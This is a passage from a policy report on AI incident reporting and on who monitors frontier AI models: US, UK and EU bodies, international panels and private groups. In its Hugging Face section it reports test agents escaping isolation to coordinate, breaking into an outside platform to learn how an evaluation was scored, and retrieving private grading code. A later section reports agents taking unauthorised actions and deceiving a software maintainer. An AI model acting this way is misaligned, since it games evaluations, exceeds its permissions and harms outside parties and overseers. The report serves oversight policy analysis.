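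SB 53 offers a neater solution by letting California's emergency office recognise a federal reporting duty that is at least as strict as the state's own. A company that chooses to follow the federal duty then satisfies California's as well, and the office must withdraw its recognition if the federal duty no longer meets that standard. Companies would send one report in normal times, and the state duty would return if the federal government stopped collecting reports. Congress could get a similar result by making preemption conditional, for example by having it lapse in any year when the Under Secretary failed to publish the incident report on time.

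### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to someone who can punish it. American pilots who reported their mistakes faced the same risk. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

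The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since, with FAA funding.

When a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, analysts read it and may call the person for details. They then stamp the date on the slip that carries the person's name, return it and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database, and they warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

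The pilot can use the returned slip to prove that they filed a report. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who can show that they reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

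Because reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report. The FAA could also stop funding it. But the system has lasted 50 years under presidents of both parties, probably because airlines, pilots and the regulator all find it useful.

Unlike aviation's reporting system, the FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to bodies with enforcement powers. The Commerce Department would collect the reports, license the verifiers and, through a separate emergency power, be able to order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. State attorneys general who received the reports could sue over late or missing ones. This is reasonable for a stolen model or a mass-casualty event, because those reports should be mandatory. But it gives companies a reason to interpret near misses as events they don't have to report.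 Congress could add a voluntary channel for smaller events, run by a body with no power to punish. CAISI would be a natural candidate because it isn't a regulator.

Such a channel would be harder to keep anonymous than NASA's. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but if a report describes the AI model that is best at hacking, readers can guess which of three or four companies built it. The channel would probably work best for individual employees, who need protection from their employers more than from the government. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the Canary essay notes that the bill no longer includes the June draft's whistleblower protections.

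Aviation also has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates crashes and can demand documents. The closest American equivalent for computer systems was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was set up under an executive order in 2022 and never had the power to demand documents. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon break-in at American telephone companies.

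### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which published its account in the middle of the month, five days before OpenAI published its own. By 23 July, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, was citing the escape as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act. Kelley reports that Houchin's co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models in response.

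No AI law required Hugging Face to report anything, because the reporting duties apply to developers whose models cause an incident, not the organisations harmed. It was less clear whether OpenAI had to report.

- **California:** SB 53 was in force, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt, so the "loss of control" category probably didn't apply. OpenAI might have had to report under the deception category if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls. It could reply that this happened during an evaluation, though the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to test hacking.
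- **New York and Illinois:** neither law appears to have been in force.
- **European Union:** OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the model was not yet on the European market, the company could dispute that the duty applied. The EU could not impose fines for breaches of these duties until August.
- **CAISI:** the testing agreement is voluntary, and nothing public indicates that it requires incident reports.

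OpenAI may have filed reports in Sacramento or Brussels. The public has no way to check, because both would be confidential.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would probably have counted as loss of control. If OpenAI knew enough by the day Hugging Face published, the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen two days before OpenAI's own public account, and California's 15-day deadline ten days after it. Officials would therefore have learned of the break-in sooner under the federal bill than under California's law. The public would have learned nothing from the federal reporting until 2028 at the earliest, and then only as part of an anonymised total.

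The fullest account of what the agents did came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models and is independent of both companies. It published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

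Hugging Face and OpenAI established that the break-in had happened and whose agents were responsible, while METR supplied much of what the public knows about how the agents coordinated and why. Hugging Face could not have found this out from its own systems, because the evidence was in the agents' records at OpenAI. METR's findings are more useful for preventing a repeat, but METR has no legal power to demand records. It could investigate only because OpenAI let it, and the next company may refuse.

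OpenAI's experience since then might encourage a refusal. California sued the company on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit may well be justified, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that a detailed public account of an incident can help the other side in court.

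Another episode that month had no outside victim. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The public knows about this because OpenAI disclosed it. Hugging Face would have had no reason to know, and California's law probably did not require a report unless the deception category applied.

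## Monitoring by other governments and international bodies

After CAISI reportedly received an order in June 2026 to stop publishing, the UK AI Security Institute kept publishing its own results. In August, the European Union gained the legal power to inspect frontier developers' models. Foreign monitors can fill part of the gap when an American administration stops publishing. But most frontier developers are American, and twice in 2026 the US government restricted which of their models foreigners could test.

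### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first published results in May 2024, from tests of models already publicly available. The institute has continued to publish under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. In December 2025 it released a report on trends in frontier AI that drew on two years of testing, according to Computer Weekly.

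In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests in its own laboratory. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in one case a software maintainer spotted malicious code from an agent and refused to approve it. The institute had never before seen an agent deceive a real person so seriously without being prompted to. It had reasons not to publish, because the agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs.

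The institute has no statute of its own and is part of a government department, so ministers could close it or cut its budget of about £66 million a year without asking Parliament to change the law. They have already moved it once. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July the government abolished the institute's parent ministry and transferred responsibility for AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

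CAISI staff moved closer to the White House a few months later, and critics expected political interference. In Britain, the August report came out after a similar move, which suggests that working near the head of government does not by itself silence a monitor. But the British case also shows how little separates monitoring from advising the government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung, the institute's new vice-chair and former chief technology officer, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September. Leung can take the institute's findings straight to the centre of government, but now also advises the people who may least want to hear them, because the taskforce exists partly to promote growth.

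In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that the institute stopped looking at bias and free speech and concentrated on cybersecurity and crime. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Computer Weekly that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the renaming changed the institute's public description more than its testing.

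### Access to American models

Developers lend the institute unreleased models by choice. In 2026 it became clear that the US government could influence that choice.

On 12 June, three days after the press reported CAISI's order to stop publishing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered people who defend computer networks in allied countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and it also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some companies, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The department lifted the ban on 30 June, but ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

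By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access, and Anthropic did not explain its decision. This could have been an isolated case, since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

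Withholding models from British testers soon looked more like a policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

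On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release. However, the White House could make the same request again. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had argued in September that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any UK strategy that relied on the British testing institute for more than two years "unserious".

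Without early access, the institute could still test many closed models by paying for them like any other customer, but it would start later and would usually have to test with the safeguards switched on. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way, because Anthropic offers that model only to approved partners.

### A British law or international principles

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI policy. They include the lack of a legal power to access models and of any duty to report incidents. A call for a dedicated AI bill had also come from Parliament in September.

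The British government wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which Britain would pursue as G20 president in 2027. Two months earlier, Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

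Britain has reasonable grounds for waiting. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, as the committee acknowledges, and Britain can regulate them only if they do business in Britain. A company that disliked a British testing law could delay its products in Britain, which would cost it much less than delaying them across the EU. But an international compact might take years to agree, might not be binding, and would have little effect on access to American models unless the US government supported it.

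The case for waiting also doesn't apply to the institute itself, because Parliament could give it a legal mandate and a duty to publish without placing any duty on a foreign company. ControlAI, a campaign group, notes that the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory basis. Such a law would not have secured Mythos 5.1, but it would stop a future minister from closing the institute without a vote.

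### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024. Unlike the British institute, the office can compel developers to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its powers over general-purpose models under three articles of the AI Act:

- **Article 91:** the office can demand documents and information.
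- **Article 92:** if these are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. The developer must provide access, which can include source code.
- **Article 93:** the office can require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but did not delay the office's powers over general-purpose models.

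The office used its new powers quickly, making its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

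These investigations could show how far the office's powers reach. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might still treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though some lawyers doubt it can. If the companies won that argument, the office could inspect models on sale in Europe but would have a weaker claim to information about models that developers use only internally.

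It also has few staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. A study that Christoph cites recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

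The Commission cannot abolish these powers alone, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the Act. But it can choose not to use them. The Commission also handles the EU's trade relations, and in July, after it announced an €890 million fine for Google, Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". A Commission worried about tariffs could postpone an investigation for months without breaking any law.

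The office's main weakness for public monitoring is that it has no duty to publish its evaluations. It briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on capabilities and incidents in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), but a briefing does not replace a public report. The office may be able to get the evidence that CAISI cannot publish and then keep it confidential too.

### Four shared bodies

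Several international bodies also track AI. None of them has the power to make a developer hand over a model.

| Body | Who runs or pays for it | Who could stop it | If the United States withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The British government | British ministers | The report could continue, as it did in 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN, with help from its agencies | A majority of the General Assembly | The panel would lose money and influence |
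| Network of national AI institutes | Its ten members | No single member, though any can leave | The others would lose CAISI's expertise and shared tests |
| OECD incident monitor | OECD staff | The OECD's member governments | The OECD would lose its largest contributor |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but do not control the text. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so closing the institute would disrupt the report as well as the institute's own monitoring.

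The report's team dropped four subjects, including bias and privacy, and issued two short updates in late 2025 because developments were outpacing a yearly report. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 edition, which still came out because Britain was paying and the writers did not need every government's approval. The report summarises existing evidence and does not test models itself, so its writers would have less to summarise if CAISI and its foreign counterparts published less.

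The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and are supposed to report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the American vote could not stop the panel. A loss of funding is a greater danger to the panel, because the United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and often pays late.

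The network of national institutes is a looser arrangement. Its members, which include Japan, South Korea and the EU, mainly run joint exercises and agree on testing methods. No treaty binds them, so a government can leave by not attending meetings. Some cooperation could outlast the network because members also work in pairs, as CAISI and the British institute did when they assessed Kimi K3.

The OECD incident monitor is the least vulnerable to governments that withhold information, because it draws its cases from news reports. It could have recorded the Hugging Face break-in even if every government had stayed silent. But relying on news reports also means it cannot count incidents that developers report confidentially to California or Brussels. Its funding is less secure, because the United States contributes nearly a fifth of the OECD's core budget and member governments decide how the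 organisation spends it.

### What happened to the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, shows how an international assessment can continue when its most important member leaves. Volunteer scientists write its reports from published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. When the first Trump administration stopped funding it in 2017, European governments paid more to make up the difference.

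The second Trump administration went further, keeping US officials away from an IPCC planning meeting in China in February 2025. That month NASA also ended a contract for staff who supported one of the panel's three working groups. American universities and a scientific society then organised author nominations, which the government would normally do. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. The panel has continued preparing its next assessment, with American scientists among the authors.

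The panel was therefore able to replace American money and nominations, but American measurements would be harder to replace. The United States supports about half of the roughly 4,000 Argo floats, which record the temperature and saltiness of the oceans, and its satellites supply much of the other data that climate scientists use. If the government stopped collecting these data, the IPCC could still publish on time, but its reports would rest on weaker evidence.

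AI monitoring depends on the United States even more than ocean monitoring does. Any government with enough money can measure ocean temperatures, but it can't independently test an unreleased model on an American company's servers.

Giving every government a say has also delayed the IPCC's work. By the end of 2025, its members had failed at several meetings to agree on a timetable for the next reports, and the objections came mainly from countries other than the United States. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, avoids such delays because governments do not approve its text, but they may find it easier to ignore a report they never endorsed.

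### What foreign testers can cover

CAISI kept publishing on open-weight Chinese models, so foreign testers had less need to cover them. In 2026, public results were lacking for closed American models, the ones for which foreign testers depend most on American companies.

Several monitors give less protection if one decision can stop them all from reporting. If three national monitors each had a 20% chance of stopping in a given year, for unrelated reasons, all three would stop in only 0.8% of years. Adding a 10% yearly chance that the US government both stops its own centre from publishing and blocks foreign access would raise that to 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). The 10% is only illustrative, but in June 2026 officials took both kinds of action within a few days.

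In response to the June ban, researchers at the University of Surrey proposed that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government might have protected the British institute's access in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold their models. But a later president could probably abandon such a guarantee as easily as an executive order unless Congress had approved it.

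The EU has more leverage because it can fine a company that refuses access. If the White House asked OpenAI to keep a model from the AI Office, OpenAI would have to weigh that request against a possible fine of 3% of its turnover. A company could avoid the conflict by not offering the model in the EU. That would be expensive for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but much cheaper for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected partners can use.

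## Rescuing data and monitoring from outside government

When a government stops publishing data, private groups can copy what it has released, sue to have removed material restored, or continue the data collection themselves. Americans tried all three in 2025. Copying was quick and cheap, and lawsuits restored many health pages, but neither produced new data. Continuing the collection was much harder. Private groups monitoring AI could collect data on models already on sale, but not on unreleased models or incidents that companies keep to themselves.

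### Copying past data

The Data Rescue Project, a network of volunteers, formed in February 2025 as federal agencies were taking down pages on gender, diversity and climate. Its members copied more than 2,500 datasets from over 90 agencies in a year, according to its *A Year in Data Rescue*. More than 900 people took part. The MacArthur Foundation gave the project $100,000, largely for storage.

The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School had started earlier. Its *Data.gov Archive Search* covers 311,604 datasets that the lab has copied from the government's main data catalogue since 2024. They take up 17.9 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

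Estimates of how much federal data the public has lost vary widely because people count different things. A report by Christopher Marcum, summarised in the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, found that agencies had removed about 3,000 to 4,000 datasets from public access. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* counts 28 data products that the government had stopped producing by July 2026. A volunteer's copy can replace a file that an agency takes down, but it can't supply the new data that would have come from a survey the agency ended, even though the old files may stay online.

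A copied file can also be useless if nobody knows what its columns mean. Volunteers therefore write a short description of everything they save, according to a Guardian report that beSpacific reposted as *The race to save US government datasets before they're deleted*. They also have to copy data before the government changes or removes it. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, and because nobody had archived the earlier version, the Federation of American Scientists could not work out how the bureau had reclassified people.

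Anyone could copy CAISI's published reports in a few minutes. Regularly copying its website would also preserve pages like the description of its testing agreements, which the Commerce Department deleted in May 2026. But the centre's test questions, transcripts and unpublished scores are on government computers that volunteers can't access.

### Restoring access through the courts

On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told federal agencies to take down public material that promoted "gender ideology". Health agencies removed pages and datasets that doctors used at work. Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees, sued on 4 February, and a week later Judge John Bates gave the agencies until the end of the day to restore the pages (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel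 Management*).

In July Bates cancelled the instruction itself. He found that OPM had exceeded its legal authority and that agency staff had two days or less to comply, with no detailed reasons. His order in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) required health agencies to restore the pages to their 29 January versions. The plaintiffs listed 222 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025) records that the agencies had dealt with all of them by 12 December, ten months after the lawsuit began. Both sides asked the court to award the plaintiffs $55,000 for legal costs, a low amount for a federal case.

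Another group of medical organisations sued in Seattle and settled in September 2025. The health department agreed to restore more than 100 websites and resources, according to PBS News' *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*.

The doctors won partly because the government had acted carelessly. An agency that took its time and gave reasons could probably have removed many of the same pages lawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* notes that the law on the Data.gov catalogue covers how agencies add information but not whether they may remove it. An agency must normally consult the public before changing a survey, but the Federation of American Scientists found that it can usually end one without consulting anybody.

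A court victory can also leave readers with less than they had before. Agencies added notices to the restored pages calling their contents inaccurate, and Bates ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge those notices. The order covered existing pages and did not require anyone to collect new data. Another court order brought back the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure of how badly a disaster would affect each community, but the government no longer updates it.

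If officials deleted CAISI's report on Kimi K3, a company that used it to decide how fast to patch its systems might have standing to sue, as the doctors did. But a judge couldn't restore public access to the assessments of American models that CAISI never published.

### Continuing to collect

Until May 2025, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, kept a database of disasters that caused at least $1 billion in damage. The database listed 403 such disasters from 1980 to 2024. An official told NBC News that the project cost about $300,000 a year, took up a lot of staff time and produced uncertain estimates that had no effect on decisions (*Senate Democrats want to revive a NOAA database*, 2025). But insurers and members of Congress had been using the estimates.

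Adam Smith, the scientist who ran the database, left NOAA that spring after what he described as pressure to stop the work, according to Bloomberg's *Researchers are resurrecting billion-dollar-disaster tool Trump killed* (2025). Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired him. It relaunched the database on 22 October with the full archive and the same peer-reviewed methods (Climate Central, 2025). The gap lasted about five and a half months. In January, the group published its first full-year result, a count of 23 disasters in 2025 that cost $115 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Private Sector Revives Climate Disaster Database After Federal Tracking Was Halted* (2026).

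NOAA usually reported wildfire damage by region and season, but Smith wanted to estimate the cost of individual fires. Climate Central has since done this in *Billion-Dollar U.S. Wildfires*, which finds that fires causing at least $1 billion in damage were five times as frequent in the last 20 years as in the previous 20.

The revival still depends on the government. Smith told ABC News (*Billion-dollar disaster data returns*, 2025) that Climate Central had replicated all of NOAA's data sources and partnerships. Many of those sources are federal agencies that have also had cuts. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* warns that revived tools like this one will decay if new federal data stop arriving.

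The Demographic and Health Surveys were far larger. Since 1984 the United States had helped pay for more than 400 household surveys in over 90 countries, covering subjects such as child deaths, HIV and fertility. PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) dates the end of the programme to 24 February 2025. The government cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, which ran the surveys, and halted more than two dozen surveys under way, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

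The surveys matter most where governments have little other data. In the least developed countries, they supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths used in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave $39 million to keep the programme going and Bloomberg Philanthropies another $4 million. By May 2026 ICF had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way.

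The old contract was worth about $47 million a year over five years. The two donations come to about $14 million a year over the three years of the Gates grant, or 30% as much. Host countries and other donors pay for some surveys, so the programme's total budget has probably fallen by less than 70%. But it has paused its clinic surveys and questionnaire updates, and it has attracted few new donors. The Gates grant ends in 2028. Jacob Adetunji of the foundation said the money gave the programme three years to find a permanent solution, and that he did not know whether anyone would find one.

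The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) came back because the government changed its mind. The network combines crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger up to nine months ahead, so that aid groups can send food before people starve. It went offline in early 2025, when the administration froze foreign aid, and its website returned at the end of June (NPR, 2025). According to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*, the original contractors gradually restarted the work, and the State Department took over managing the network.

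In summer 2026 FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia, where 6.5 million people faced acute food insecurity. Its 14 August outlook also left out Afghanistan and Yemen. The administration had cut aid to all three countries. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that after aid groups and former officials protested, the State Department promised to resume coverage in September. The department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. That may be true, but readers could not tell whether Somalia was missing for one of those reasons or because the results would have embarrassed the department. FEWS NET had also published nothing on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025.

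### The food survey that nobody replaced

For 30 years the Census Bureau asked American households whether they had skipped meals or run short of food for lack of money. The Agriculture Department (USDA) used the answers for a yearly report on food security. On 20 September 2025, USDA (2025) announced that it would end the report, which it called redundant, costly and politicised. The last edition, published that December, found that 13.7% of households had been food insecure in 2024.

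The US government cut its food survey at a bad time for evaluating changes to food stamps, the main federal programme helping poor households buy food. About 4.7 million people have lost those benefits since a 2025 law tightened the rules, according to To Vima's *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns* (2026). The Urban Institute and the University of Southern California still survey households about food, but researchers consider their figures less complete and harder to compare with the old ones, and nobody collects comparable figures on children.

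Much of the difficulty is scale. The old survey covered about 40,000 households, according to CSPI, a consumer group. Treated as a simple random sample, a survey of that size can reliably detect a year-to-year change of about half a percentage point. A survey of 5,000 households can reliably detect only changes of about 1.4 points or more, so it might miss a rise in food insecurity from 13.7% to 14.7% that the larger survey would show.

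The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, concluded that none of the other national surveys that use USDA's questions could serve as a replacement (FRAC, 2025). Maine passed a law in March 2026 to run its own yearly survey, but that helps only Maine.

### What decided the outcome

Anyone can reuse the food survey's questions, and at least one of its former USDA specialists now works at a university. Households answered voluntarily, so a replacement would not need the legal power to compel answers. But someone would have to pay for tens of thousands of interviews every year, and nobody seems to have offered.

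The government shut down the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which held records of misconduct by federal officers. No private group could rebuild it, even with unlimited money, because only the agencies had the records.

| Series | Could outsiders get the inputs? | Did staff and methods carry over? | Who pays now? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar disasters | Yes, though many are federal | Yes | Climate Central | Revived after about five and a half months |
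| Demographic and Health Surveys | Yes, with host countries' help | Yes, under the same contractor | Mainly the Gates Foundation, until 2028 | Continues with less coverage |
| FEWS NET | Partly | Yes, under the same contractors | The US government | Returned, with countries missing |
| US food security | Only by interviewing households | The questions did, the sample did not | Nobody at that scale | Not replaced |
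| Police misconduct | No | No | Nobody | Lost |

Climate Central had everything it needed: data it could obtain, a scientist who knew the work, published methods, and money. It also did not have to compel anyone. Cheap programmes are much easier to save than expensive ones, but even ample foundation funding could not have saved the misconduct database.

### Private monitors of AI

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Its staff measure how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They also review developers' risk reports. METR relies on donations, including $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It does not take payment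 from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits.

The companies set the terms of this access. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR's staff early use of the model, showed them its reasoning and answered questions about how it had been trained. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, a condition METR disclosed. The report may have been fair, but if OpenAI had objected to a finding, readers might never have learned of it.

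Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, works mainly from public information. Its researchers estimate how much computing power companies used to train their models, compare models across many tests, and use satellite images and building permits to track data centre construction. Anyone can download the data. Epoch's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, a foundation known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The foundation's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Epoch compares.

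Epoch has also taken money from a company it measures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and received most of the solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, and Epoch kept back about 50 solutions as a check. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. A government testing centre would face pressure from politicians, but it would have little reason to give a developer the answers in return for funding.

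The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm from AI since 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs it with grants, partner organisations and volunteers. Members of the public submit news stories, which editors check and group by event. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Like the OECD's monitor, it misses events that journalists don't hear about.

Artificial Analysis is a company that publishes scores, prices and speeds for leading models, often within days of their release, and makes its money from subscriptions and private testing. It runs most of its tests through the same paid access as any other customer, so a developer would find it hard to shut the company out. AI developers are among its customers, but it doesn't charge them to appear in its public rankings. Its subscribers mostly want to know which model to buy, rather than which model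 could help someone attack a hospital.

### What private groups could take over

If CAISI closed tomorrow, private groups could take over some of its work within weeks. They would find it easiest to test open-weight Chinese models, the only kind CAISI has assessed publicly since June 2026. They have less to offer in the areas with the least public information.

| Government function | Could private groups take it over? |
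|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models | At once |
| Testing closed models on general sale | At once, with safeguards switched on |
| Counting incidents in the news | They already do |
| Testing closed models before release | Only if the developer agrees |
| Receiving reports that the law requires | No, unless a law names them as recipients |
| Testing with classified information | No, unless the government clears them |

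Even for models on general sale, developers' terms of service usually forbid customers from trying to get round safeguards, and a tester who does so may lose their account. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Some companies have programmes for outside researchers but choose who gets in.

Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon is the clearest case of a test that needs the government. A tester has to know whether the model's advice is correct to judge whether it is dangerous, and many of the correct answers are secret under US law. A private group could record that a model answered a question, but could not determine whether the answer would work. An FFRDC could employ people with the necessary clearances, but only while its government contract lasted.

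Money is a smaller obstacle than it was for the food survey. The $17 million donation to METR, though spread over several years, was larger than CAISI's annual budget of about $10 million. But a few foundations provide much of the funding, and donors can lose interest quickly. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and anyone running an AI monitor could face a similar loss of funding.

An outside group could take on only some of CAISI's staff and methods. AI testers move easily between companies, non-profits and government, so a private group could probably hire some of CAISI's people, as Climate Central hired Smith. Smith was able to restart his series because NOAA's methods were already public, but a scientist leaving CAISI could not lawfully take unpublished test questions. If CAISI published its scoring rules, retired questions and full results for open-weight models while it was still running,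 an outside group would have much more to work with. Staff could deposit the more sensitive material with a trusted archive.

Private results would also carry less weight than a government's. American embassies used to publish air quality readings in foreign cities, and the Federation of American Scientists cites research showing that pollution fell substantially as a result. Others can still measure the air there, but the embassy readings gave residents another government's numbers to compare with those of their own officials. If the US government found an American model dangerous, the developer would similarly struggle to dismiss the finding as the opinion of a rival or a campaign group.

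### Does a private substitute make it easier for a government to stop?

Private monitors might make it easier to close public ones. A budget official who sees METR and Artificial Analysis publishing scores could argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for more, and the companies being tested might agree.

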